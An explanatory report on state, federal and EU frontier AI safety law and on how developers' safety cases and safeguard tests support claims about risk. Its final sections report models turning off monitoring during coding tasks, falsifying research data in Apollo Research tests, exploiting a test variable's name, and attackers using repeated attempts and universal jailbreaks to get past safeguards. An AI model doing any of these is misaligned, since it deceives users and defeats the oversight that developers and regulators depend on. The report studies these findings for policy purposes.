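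The RAISE Act's new section on developers' safety duties does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The closest remaining language is a finding about "due care" that New York copied almost word for word from SB 53. The final act also lacks the audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes. The penalties fell too, to a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Hochul's office when she announced the agreement.

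New York's act is still stricter than California's in some respects. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten subjects, which makes a vague answer riskier. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If a company has enough evidence for that belief on March 1 but confirms the incident only on March 10, New York's deadline is March 4. California's is March 25 if "discovering" an incident means confirming it, though a court might count from March 1 instead.

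New York will also have an office within its Department of Financial Services dedicated to receiving reports and writing rules. Large developers must file disclosure statements with the office and pay assessments toward its costs. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law, 2026), the office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information. The office must also agree to a developer's schedule for reporting internal risks, whereas California lets the developer choose any reasonable schedule. These powers are modest, but officials who deal with the same few companies every quarter may learn to recognize a poor risk assessment.

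### Audits in Illinois

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act as generally following the California and New York laws, requiring frameworks, transparency reports and published justifications for material changes. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the act also excludes the same risks from "catastrophic risk", including risk from information already publicly accessible in a similar form.

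The Illinois act's main innovation is a yearly audit. Starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later, the company must hire an independent third party to check its compliance. The auditor must have demonstrated expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflict of interest, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditor's report must assess the company's internal controls and whether the company substantially complied with the act. The company must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send both to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

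The audit checks compliance, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes its subject as the act's framework requirements. An auditor can therefore find that a company skipped a test it had promised, which outsiders might not otherwise discover. The auditor probably couldn't fail a company for promising too little, as long as its framework covers everything the act lists.

Incident reports are due within 72 hours, as in New York. Carahsoft, which supplies technology to government agencies, lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, which expressly denies private individuals the right to sue under it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini finds the same bar in New York's law, but no equally explicit one in California's.

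Illinois also protects whistleblowers. It requires an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates and quarterly summaries, all of which California's SB 53 already requires, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the channel as going beyond California's approach. The audit is what Illinois adds to California's requirements.

### California's laws on auditors

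In September 2026, California regulated auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire any. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set up a system for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the system as voluntary, and the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't make hiring one of these organizations a condition of developing or deploying AI in California.

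Under an early version of SB 813, private organizations designated by the attorney general would have certified AI models, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Developers would have had a strong reason to volunteer for certification. If someone sued over an injury or property damage, a developer whose model was certified at the time would have had a "rebuttable presumption" that it had exercised reasonable care.

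In the worm case, the hospital would have had to challenge the certificate as well as the company's conduct. A jury might have been reluctant to call the company careless after an organization the state chose had approved its model. The company would also have had an incentive to find the most lenient certifier.

The legislature removed the presumption, and the signed law gives a developer no defense. It provides only that having been audited under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The company could show the jury that it had hired an auditor, and the hospital could respond that the auditor had found no repeat test. The law also rules out liability "solely" for failing to meet one of these standards, though a plaintiff can probably still cite such a failure in a broader argument about care.

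AB 1405 regulates a wider group, anyone who audits an AI system's controls or processes for compliance with state law. From January 1, 2029, auditors must register with the state before offering or conducting such an audit. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they can't evaluate their own work, must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access they had, and must keep their records for ten years. They can't seek a job with the company while auditing it. Earlier versions would also have barred them from accepting one until 12 months after the audit, but the final text lets them join the company as soon as the audit ends. The act gives audited developers no presumption or defense, and registering an auditor doesn't mean the state endorses it.

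### The EU's duty to reduce risk

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society that arises from the most advanced capabilities. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer can contest the classification, and the Commission can designate models trained with less computation.

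Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk. They must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and secure their models adequately. These duties have applied since August 2025. The article doesn't specify how far developers must reduce risk, but it legally requires them to mitigate it, whatever their own protocols promise.

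The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to set criteria in advance for deciding whether each systemic risk is acceptable, normally as tiers of measurable capability. Signatories must justify the criteria and apply them with a safety margin that allows for the limits of their tests and the possibility that their safeguards will fail. They may proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must take further measures, which can include withholding or withdrawing the model.

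This is the closest rule now in force to "reasonable assurance" as the June 2024 text of SB 1047 used the term. Uncertainty counts against release, because a developer with weak tests needs a wider safety margin and shouldn't proceed without one. But the developer makes the first judgment of what risk is acceptable, and the Code sets no figure for the acceptable chance of a pandemic. Signatories submit their frameworks and model reports to the Commission's AI Office, which can dispute the reasoning. Meta declined to sign, so it must show by other means that it meets Article 55.

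The Code is also stricter about incidents. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved, even if nobody has been hurt.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had powers that no American state has. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model for that purpose. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can require mitigation, and it can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine developers that intentionally or negligently break the rules. A developer may still release a model without the Commission's prior approval.

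### A weak protocol, faithfully followed

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue publishes a protocol that covers all ten subjects in SB 53. Under the protocol, the company will treat a model as dangerous only if a person with no scientific training could use it, with no other help, to build a working biological weapon. A biologist would object that a model could greatly help a trained graduate student long before it reached this threshold. The protocol says that two employees will test each model against the threshold for 40 hours and that the company doesn't use outside assessors. The company runs the tests, publishes an accurate summary and releases the model.

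The company has probably not violated SB 53. The attorney general's best argument would start from the act's definition of a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". He might argue that if no realistic model could cross the threshold, the document mitigates nothing and so isn't a framework. Courts must interpret the act liberally, which helps him a little. A judge might accept the argument against an obvious sham, but applying it to a merely poor protocol would mean inventing a minimum standard that the legislature chose not to write. The company would be at greater legal risk if it advertised its testing as rigorous, because that claim might be misleading.

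New York's final act would probably produce the same result once in force, because this protocol is detailed, though weak. The early print would have given the state a much better case, because it required "reasonable protections" that would appropriately reduce the risk if they worked, and it banned deployment when the risk was unreasonable. In Illinois, an auditor in 2028 would confirm that the employees had worked their 40 hours and might also criticize the threshold, but that criticism would probably not establish a violation. SB 813 and AB 1405 would apply to the company only if it hired an auditor.

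In Europe the company would probably be in breach, because forty hours of testing by two employees falls far short of the state of the art and the company has hardly assessed the danger from trained users. If it had signed the Code, it would also have to justify a threshold that leaves almost no safety margin. The maximum fine would be about $60 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. The Commission could also evaluate the model and order changes before anyone misused it.

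Suppose a second company promises 500 hours of testing by outside biologists and completes only 450 before release. It has tested more than eleven times as long as the first company, with better testers. Yet only the second company has failed to comply with its own framework, and California can fine it. The attorney general would have to consider how severe the violation was and might well take no action. Even so, a lawyer would advise either company to promise less.

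### Disclosure in place of a safety standard

Supporters of disclosure can reply that legislators don't know what the right protocol is. Tests that seemed adequate for one generation of models may be useless for the next, and a statute that named them would be out of date before a legislature could amend it. The California legislature took roughly this view in SB 53's findings. It observed that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily but were not all reporting consistently, and it called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective" reporting. Once the protocols are public, researchers can criticize them, customers can compare them, and a later legislature can write better rules.

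This is a good reason to keep particular tests out of a statute, but a weaker reason to leave out a limit on risk altogether. A ban on "unreasonable risk" would limit risk without prescribing a test. Its meaning would change as the science improved, as the meaning of reasonable care has changed in negligence law. However, a developer could not be sure in advance what risks a court would tolerate.

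The argument about honesty seems stronger. Ramakrishnan worries that liability discourages companies from investigating their own models, and a ban on unreasonable risk could do the same. Under SB 53, a company can publish bad results without admitting a violation, so it has less reason to hide them, though they could still frighten customers and be used in a later negligence suit.

The objection is that disclosure only works if someone can act on the information. The public sees summaries of the risk assessments, from which companies can remove trade secrets and anything that might harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A customer who wants a cheap and capable model may not care how it would behave if a terrorist used it. The victims of a pandemic would have had no dealings with the developer and no chance to choose a safer one.

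Companies can also lower their own standards. SB 53 lets a large developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. A company could raise its threshold for danger, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. It would have to publish summaries of its risk assessments at release, so a careful reader might notice the change, but no one would have the power to stop the release on the ground that the new threshold was too high.

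Some New York legislators want to address this without giving up disclosure. One State Senate bill would require the new office to adopt rules by July 1, 2028 setting minimum standards for frameworks, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". Another deals with outside verification that developers follow their frameworks. Neither proposal is part of the act that takes effect in January. Putting the minimum in regulations would answer much of the argument about flexibility, because an office can revise a rule faster than a legislature can revise a statute. It would also require the office to decide what level of risk is unreasonable, which all three state legislatures have avoided.

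### How promises harden into a standard of care

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, can bind a large developer to its published protocol more tightly than the developer intended. Before then, a developer that ignored its own voluntary protocol mainly risked embarrassment or a claim that it had deceived people. Now a large developer can be fined for failing to follow the framework it wrote.

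Protocols can also affect negligence suits, where courts compare a company's conduct with its industry's. Suppose four of the five leading developers promise to repeat their full safety tests after every patch, and their transparency reports show that they do. If the fifth is the company in the worm case, the hospital can show the jury those documents and no longer needs a former employee to explain normal industry practice. The jury may then expect the company to have repeated its tests too, even though it never promised to.

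SB 53 encourages developers to adopt each other's safety practices by requiring them to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". Once several companies adopt a practice, the others must at least explain how they approach it. An explanation such as "we considered repeat testing and decided that it would delay our release" would be lawful, but it would reflect badly on the developer in court.

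The bars on private suits in New York and Illinois limit this process but probably don't stop it. The hospital couldn't sue for a violation of either act, and a judge would be less willing to treat the violation as conclusive evidence of negligence because the legislature had refused private enforcement. But the hospital could still bring an ordinary negligence claim and offer the protocol as evidence. California's SB 53 doesn't "limit any rights or remedies under existing law", so complying with it doesn't give the weak company immunity.

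The same process could lower the standard. If lawyers persuade all five companies to cut their promises from 500 hours of testing to 50, the plaintiff loses her comparison, and the defendants can present 50 hours as normal practice. The rule on modifications gives her some help, because a company that makes this cut must publish the new version and justify the change, and a jury can read both versions.

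## Proposals for a federal duty of care in the United States

The state frontier laws set no minimum level of safety. In September 2026 a few US senators were negotiating a federal bill that might set one through a duty of care. That same year, Anthropic, the White House and members of the House produced alternatives that rely more on disclosure, outside checks or an emergency power to halt a model. None had become law by early December.

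### The Senate talks

The main negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks. Most of what is known about their bill comes from unnamed aides and lobbyists. Reuters reported on September 11 that the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". Negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of models it considered unsafe, though a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of these risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons.

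Three days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary would be able to request proof that a company had taken reasonable steps, and to send government auditors to test its products so that officials would not have to rely on the company's own evidence. Thune said Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats without harming the country's position in the AI race.

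Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable". A court would probably start with the familiar factors of likelihood, severity and the burden of precautions. A commerce secretary might not, and one who wanted to promote the industry could accept almost any precaution as reasonable.

The burden of proof is also unclear. Suppose that in June the secretary asks the company in the worm case about its April release. The company has no repeat test to show, and experts are evenly divided on whether a reasonable developer would have run one. The company loses if it must demonstrate that its steps were reasonable, but wins if the secretary may only demand the records and must then prove a violation.

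Even the stricter version would be about conduct, so it would demand less than SB 1047's "reasonable assurance" on a strict reading.

The reports also leave open what penalty a breach would carry and whether injured people could sue. If the federal law displaced state negligence claims over catastrophic risks without creating a federal claim, victims would be worse off than they are now.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

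The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft of June 4, 2026. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), they split up the draft because it would otherwise have gone to as many as eight committees. *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026) dates the bill's introduction to July 23. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) dates it to June, which is apparently the date of the draft.

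The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) builds on the state laws. It would require large developers to publish and follow a safety protocol and to hire an auditor every year to check compliance. A developer counts as large if it has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. All frontier developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including the theft of model weights, even if the theft has not yet hurt anyone.

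The bill would also create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would write minimum requirements for protocols. A company that planned to have two employees test each model for 40 hours could satisfy SB 53, but it might fail a federal minimum. The effect on safety would depend on these requirements, which do not yet exist.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a government-licensed verifier. At least every six months, the verifier would assess whether the company was achieving "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

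Unlike reasonable care, this benchmark lets a developer omit a safeguard that is worth its cost. Suppose a model brings $40 billion of expected benefits a year and $10 billion of expected catastrophic losses, and a $100 million safeguard would halve the losses. Under Hand's formula, leaving out the safeguard is plainly careless, because spending $100 million would prevent $5 billion in expected losses. Under the bill's benchmark, the model passes without the safeguard, because its expected benefits exceed its expected losses.

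In other cases the benchmark is stricter than negligence. Negligence rarely stops a careful developer from releasing a model that does more harm than good, but such a model would fail the benchmark if the harm was catastrophic. A better rule would apply both tests, so that a developer had to take every worthwhile precaution and could release the model only if its benefits then outweighed the remaining risk.

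The bill doesn't directly require any developer to meet the benchmark. A very large developer would have 14 days to tell its verifier how it intended to respond to recommendations, and the verifier would give an opinion on whether the response was adequate. The penalties, up to $1 million a day for each violation, are for failing to hire a verifier, refusing access, missing reports or misrepresenting facts. A company that replied that it would not act on the recommendations would apparently pay no penalty, unless the under secretary's rules made corrective action mandatory.

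Such a reply would still be risky. The company would have to publish a redacted copy of the verifier's report, and someone who later sued for negligence could show a jury that the company had ignored an expert warning.

### Who could halt a model

The FRONTIER Act would also give the commerce secretary emergency powers to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could begin with a provisional order, which would take effect immediately and last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too immediate to wait.

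The developer would then have ten days to request a hearing, where the secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. The secretary would have 30 days to decide. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violator could go to prison for up to ten years.

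No court could review a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until the secretary had issued a final one. A company that requested a hearing on the tenth day might wait until the fortieth for a decision, with its model shut down the whole time. The federal district court in Washington could then overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Judges applying that standard usually uphold a reasonable decision, even if they would have decided differently.

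According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 would require the Commerce Department to get an order from a judge of the same Washington court before a model could be suspended. The grounds for suspension would be limited to risks from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and some serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. Under Anthropic's draft, independent evaluators would register with the department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment.

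Both bills would prevent other federal agencies from halting a model on these grounds. Anthropic has a clear interest in this rule because the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the company's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

| Proposal | What could trigger a halt | Who decides | Burden of proof | Effect on state law |
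|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate talks | The government considers a model unsafe | The government, subject to challenge in federal court | Undecided | Blocks state laws on certain risks |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | "Imminent catastrophic risk": more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Commerce secretary, with court review after a final order | The secretary at the hearing, then the developer in court | Blocks new state duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reports |
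| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale, from three listed sources | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The department has to persuade the judge | Overrides certain state laws |

The word "imminent" may restrict the secretary less than it seems. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. On a literal reading, a present risk is enough, even if the disaster is not close. A model that would give anyone expert help with a pathogen could therefore pose an imminent risk on the day of its release, even if nobody was planning an attack. A court might reject that reading because the section is about emergencies, but the secretary could reasonably argue for it from the definition.

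### Why an emergency power isn't prior approval or a duty of care

If "imminent" has its usual meaning, a power to halt models would do little in the worm case. An authority whose approval was required before release could refuse it in April because nobody had repeated the test. The commerce secretary, or the judge in Anthropic's draft, would need positive evidence of an imminent risk. A missing test is weak evidence of one, so the company could release the model.

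An emergency power also doesn't depend on fault. The secretary could halt a model that turned out to be dangerous even if the company had been careful, but couldn't use the power against carelessness alone if the model posed no imminent risk. The power wouldn't cover smaller harms either, such as a few million dollars' worth of ruined hospital scanners.

The alternatives leave other dangers unaddressed. An authority that approves a model may not foresee what users will discover months later. Under a duty of care, a developer could release a model that remained dangerous after every reasonable precaution, at least if a court judged only the precautions and not the decision to release it. An emergency power is most useful in this last case, so it makes sense that the senators were discussing it together with a duty of care.

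### Incident reports, chatbots and lawsuits

Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has published a policy framework that has no legal force. Crowell & Moring report that it would require developers to promptly report material safety and security incidents, including loss of control over autonomous agents, failures of critical safeguards, dangerous cyber capabilities and unsafe recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving AI systems). A developer might have to report a dangerous ability before anyone misused it, so officials would learn of the danger earlier than under SB 53. However, a reporting rule doesn't set a standard for how safe a model has to be.

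Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has proposed a duty of care for chatbots in her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Such a duty would require companies whose products are widely used by minors to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, according to *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* (Nonnecke, 2026). The Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act would impose a similar duty on online platforms. Nonnecke supports legislation because lawsuits usually come only after a child has been hurt.

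A reasonableness standard is easier to apply to chatbots than to catastrophic risks. A company can watch how children use its product, and courts can use existing cases about chatbots and suicide to work out what precautions to expect. Nobody has comparable experience with AI-assisted pandemics. Blackburn's duty also wouldn't help the hospital, because it protects children who use chatbots.

Critics say a duty of care would discourage innovation and burden startups. Nonnecke replies that safety rules did not destroy the car and toy industries, and that courts would probably expect less of a small startup than of a large company. Lower expectations for startups are less reassuring for frontier models, because a pathogen is just as dangerous if a small company's model helped design it.

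Two other bills would let victims sue. According to Crowell & Moring, the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and Trahan's CLAIM Act would create claims against the developers and operators of AI agents for hacking incidents. These bills might help the hospital if an agent carried out the attack, but perhaps not if a criminal used a model only to write the code.

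Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of "superintelligence" and pause advanced AI development until Congress established a federal safety agency. Representative Ted Lieu's proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their systems. It would also let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. The FRONTIER Act would allow earlier intervention.

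### The White House joint commitment

In September 2026 the White House and leading AI companies released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". As the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, summarizes it, each company undertakes to:

- adopt "robust internal controls" to monitor the capabilities and behavior of its models;
- empower an internal team to carry out those controls;
- have an external auditor evaluate how it has done both;
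- designate an independent committee of its board to oversee the team and review the auditor's reports.

The commitment is voluntary and applies only to companies that sign it. Cato thinks it may still have some force, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could act against a company that broke a public promise.

That argument is convincing for the more specific promises. If a company promised to hire an auditor and never did, the FTC could prove it fairly easily. "Robust" is much harder to enforce, since a company could point to almost any serious set of controls and say it had kept its word. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It normally has to obtain an order and can seek penalties if the company then violates it.

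Cato also suggests that courts might come to treat the commitment as an industry standard, even for companies that never signed. A plaintiff could cite it as evidence of what careful developers do, as the barge owners in *The T.J. Hooper* cited other tugs' radios. But the citation would mainly help against a company with no auditor or no internal safety team, because the commitment doesn't set a level of safety that models must meet. For the same reason, Cato goes too far in saying the audits assure the public of "the highest standards of care".

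Cato mainly objects that the document doesn't limit the government. It doesn't say who decides whether controls are robust, or whether a good audit protects a company from legal action. Cato worries that officials could punish a company by other means, such as export controls, with little need to justify themselves. The exclusivity clauses in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would partly address this worry.

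### The dispute over state laws

Federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, has probably divided supporters of AI legislation more than the safety standard has. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause targets the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The clause would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could keep their generally applicable laws, presumably including ordinary negligence law, so a harmed party such as a hospital could still sue.

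As worded, the clause might also allow a state law that bans releasing a model with an unreasonable risk, since such a ban isn't a rule about transparency, audits or incident reports. A state could then lose its disclosure rules but still pass a stricter law. The sponsors may not have intended this, and a developer would challenge it.

Supporters of preemption want one set of national rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, argued at a December 1 panel that conflicting state requirements are especially costly for small businesses. One of his examples was age verification, but the FRONTIER Act lets states keep laws that protect minors from AI. Its 10^26 threshold also excludes nearly all small businesses. The case for uniform frontier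 rules is stronger for the few large companies that might otherwise need several overlapping audits a year.

Opponents of preemption say states have acted while Congress has not. The AFL-CIO, the main US labor federation, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected to the June draft, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. That draft would have blocked state laws on model development for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, said at the December panel that three years is "a lifetime in AI". The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is narrower but has no end date.

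Trahan has since changed her approach, releasing a summary on November 19 of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Someone would still have to decide which laws are more protective. For example, a state might require incident reports within 48 hours but cover fewer kinds of incident than the federal law.

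### The president and the new Congress

President Trump said on September 14 that existing authorities give the government adequate tools, which Reuters took as a sign that he wouldn't sign a bill with new rules for AI. He has also tried to remove state rules without a federal statute. His December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In February 2026 the White House told Utah legislators that Fiefia's bill, which resembled California's SB 53, was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the state senate.

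Congress has been reluctant to preempt state laws without replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

The November elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Even with every Democrat in favor, a bill would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans. A federal duty of care therefore seems unlikely to become law before 2029 unless Trump changes his mind or many Republicans break with him.

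Some Republicans want a bill. Cruz said in November that he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, WFTV reported. But changes that make a bill more attractive to Democrats may lose it Republican votes. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's revisions and that she might go ahead without him. Besides floor preemption, her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement.

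Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a House seat in the same elections. Crowell & Moring report that he wants federal law to include independently verified safety standards, with fines for companies that violate them.

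## What a developer's own tests and safety arguments can show

Under all of these laws and bills, the first evidence about a model's safety comes from the company that built it. The company tests what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An auditor, an official or a jury may later examine the reasoning behind that decision, but they will mostly start from the company's results.

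### A safety case for one claim

A developer can set out its reasoning in a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have a history of using safety cases, but the debate about how to write them for frontier AI is new.

Take the claim that a model gives no serious help to anyone making a biological weapon. Much of the evidence that such a claim needs appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). (A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model.) OpenAI didn't write the card as a safety case or make quite this claim, but its evidence fits a four-step argument:

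1. Without safeguards, the model could help a beginner make a known pathogen, but couldn't help an expert create a new and highly dangerous one.
2. The safeguards stop beginners from getting that help.
3. They also stop people who work hard at getting around them.
4. The remaining risk is acceptable.

OpenAI used four sets of questions about laboratory work to test whether Astra could help beginners. On 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, Astra got 56% right. The threshold was 31%, roughly the score of a virologist at the 80th percentile. Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds once OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, so as a precaution the company treats the model as able to help beginners. The safety case therefore has to rely mostly on the safeguards, since it can't assume that the model is incapable.

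For experts, OpenAI used four tests of biological design. In one, the model had to predict how well bat coronaviruses would enter the cells of various mammals. The highest score was 0.45, below the threshold of 0.75, and Astra also stayed below the threshold on the other three tests.

This half of step 1 can fail in several ways. The tests are stand-ins for the real task, and OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary, having set three of them partly by surveying 14 outside experts. It also warns that its results are a lower bound, because better prompting or further training could bring out more ability. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's tests of how well that model does research. He argues that a smart user would not let the model sit idle for eight hours of a 24-hour experiment, so its failures are weak evidence of what such a user could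 get out of it.

A test can also measure the wrong thing. In a test that OpenAI is now retiring, models had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. A variable in the test environment had a name containing "single_true", and some interim versions of the model inferred from it that only one protein would bind.

Step 2 depends heavily on who writes the test requests. On OpenAI's most severe biological requests, Astra responded safely 99.8% of the time, even without the separate monitoring systems. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a safeguarded version and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. Both figures can be right, because the testers used different requests and some of the answers that got through may have been fairly harmless. But a developer could put either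 figure in a safety case, and an official who saw only the first would get a much more favorable impression of the model's safety.

Developers also combine layers of protection. If a model fails to refuse 2 in 100 dangerous requests and a separate monitor misses 5 in 100, only 1 in 1,000 gets past both, provided their mistakes are unrelated. If the same disguise works on both, as many as 2 in 100 could get through. OpenAI trains the two separately to make shared mistakes less likely. This should help, but the card gives no figure for how much.

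The definition also limits a safety case to "a given context." According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company released its latest model on September 1, 2026, in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A safety case for Fable that relied on those safeguards would not show that Mythos is safe, even though the underlying model is the same.

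### How much a run of clean tests proves

Suppose testers send 300 dangerous requests and the safeguards stop every one. If the true failure rate is p, and the trials are independent and representative of real use, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set that chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which for small p gives p ≈ 3/n

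A run of 300 trials without a failure supports a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. The developer needs about 30,000 such trials to support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would allow 100,000 failures over a billion uses.

The estimate of 100,000 failures applies when any use could cause the harm, as with an agent that misbehaves during ordinary work. For a safeguard meant to stop criminals, only the dangerous requests count. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous, a billion uses would include 10,000 dangerous requests, and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would let about one through. Outsiders usually can't tell how many dangerous requests a company receives, so they need its help to do this calculation.

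Some of the Astra tests were large enough to be informative. OpenAI reran in simulation 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts for behavior that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as turning off a monitoring system. That rate, 0.063%, is less than half that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At the same rate, a billion tasks would produce about 630,000 flags. OpenAI cautions that its employees' tasks differ from its customers', so the figure is better for comparing the two models than for predicting behavior outside the company.

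The condition most likely to fail is that the trials are representative. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. In 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm that false data would do, Astra never falsified any. The formula puts the failure rate below 0.015%. In 10,000 runs without the explanation, Astra falsified data 17 times, a rate of 0.17%, which is 11 times that limit. The calculation was correct, but the limit applied only to runs that included the explanation.

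### Attackers, and models that recognize a test

People who want to defeat a safeguard keep the requests that work and discard the rest, so their requests aren't a representative sample. Even an attacker with no skill benefits from repetition. If the true failure rate is at the upper limit that n clean trials allow at 95% confidence, someone who makes n attempts has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. After 30,000 clean trials, an attacker's script might therefore have to make roughly 30,000 attempts.

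OpenAI says it worries less about a single harmful answer from a model, because it thinks a beginner would need repeated, tailored help at many stages to build a weapon. The greater danger is a "universal jailbreak", a trick that works on many different forbidden requests, because someone who finds one doesn't have to find a new trick at each stage.

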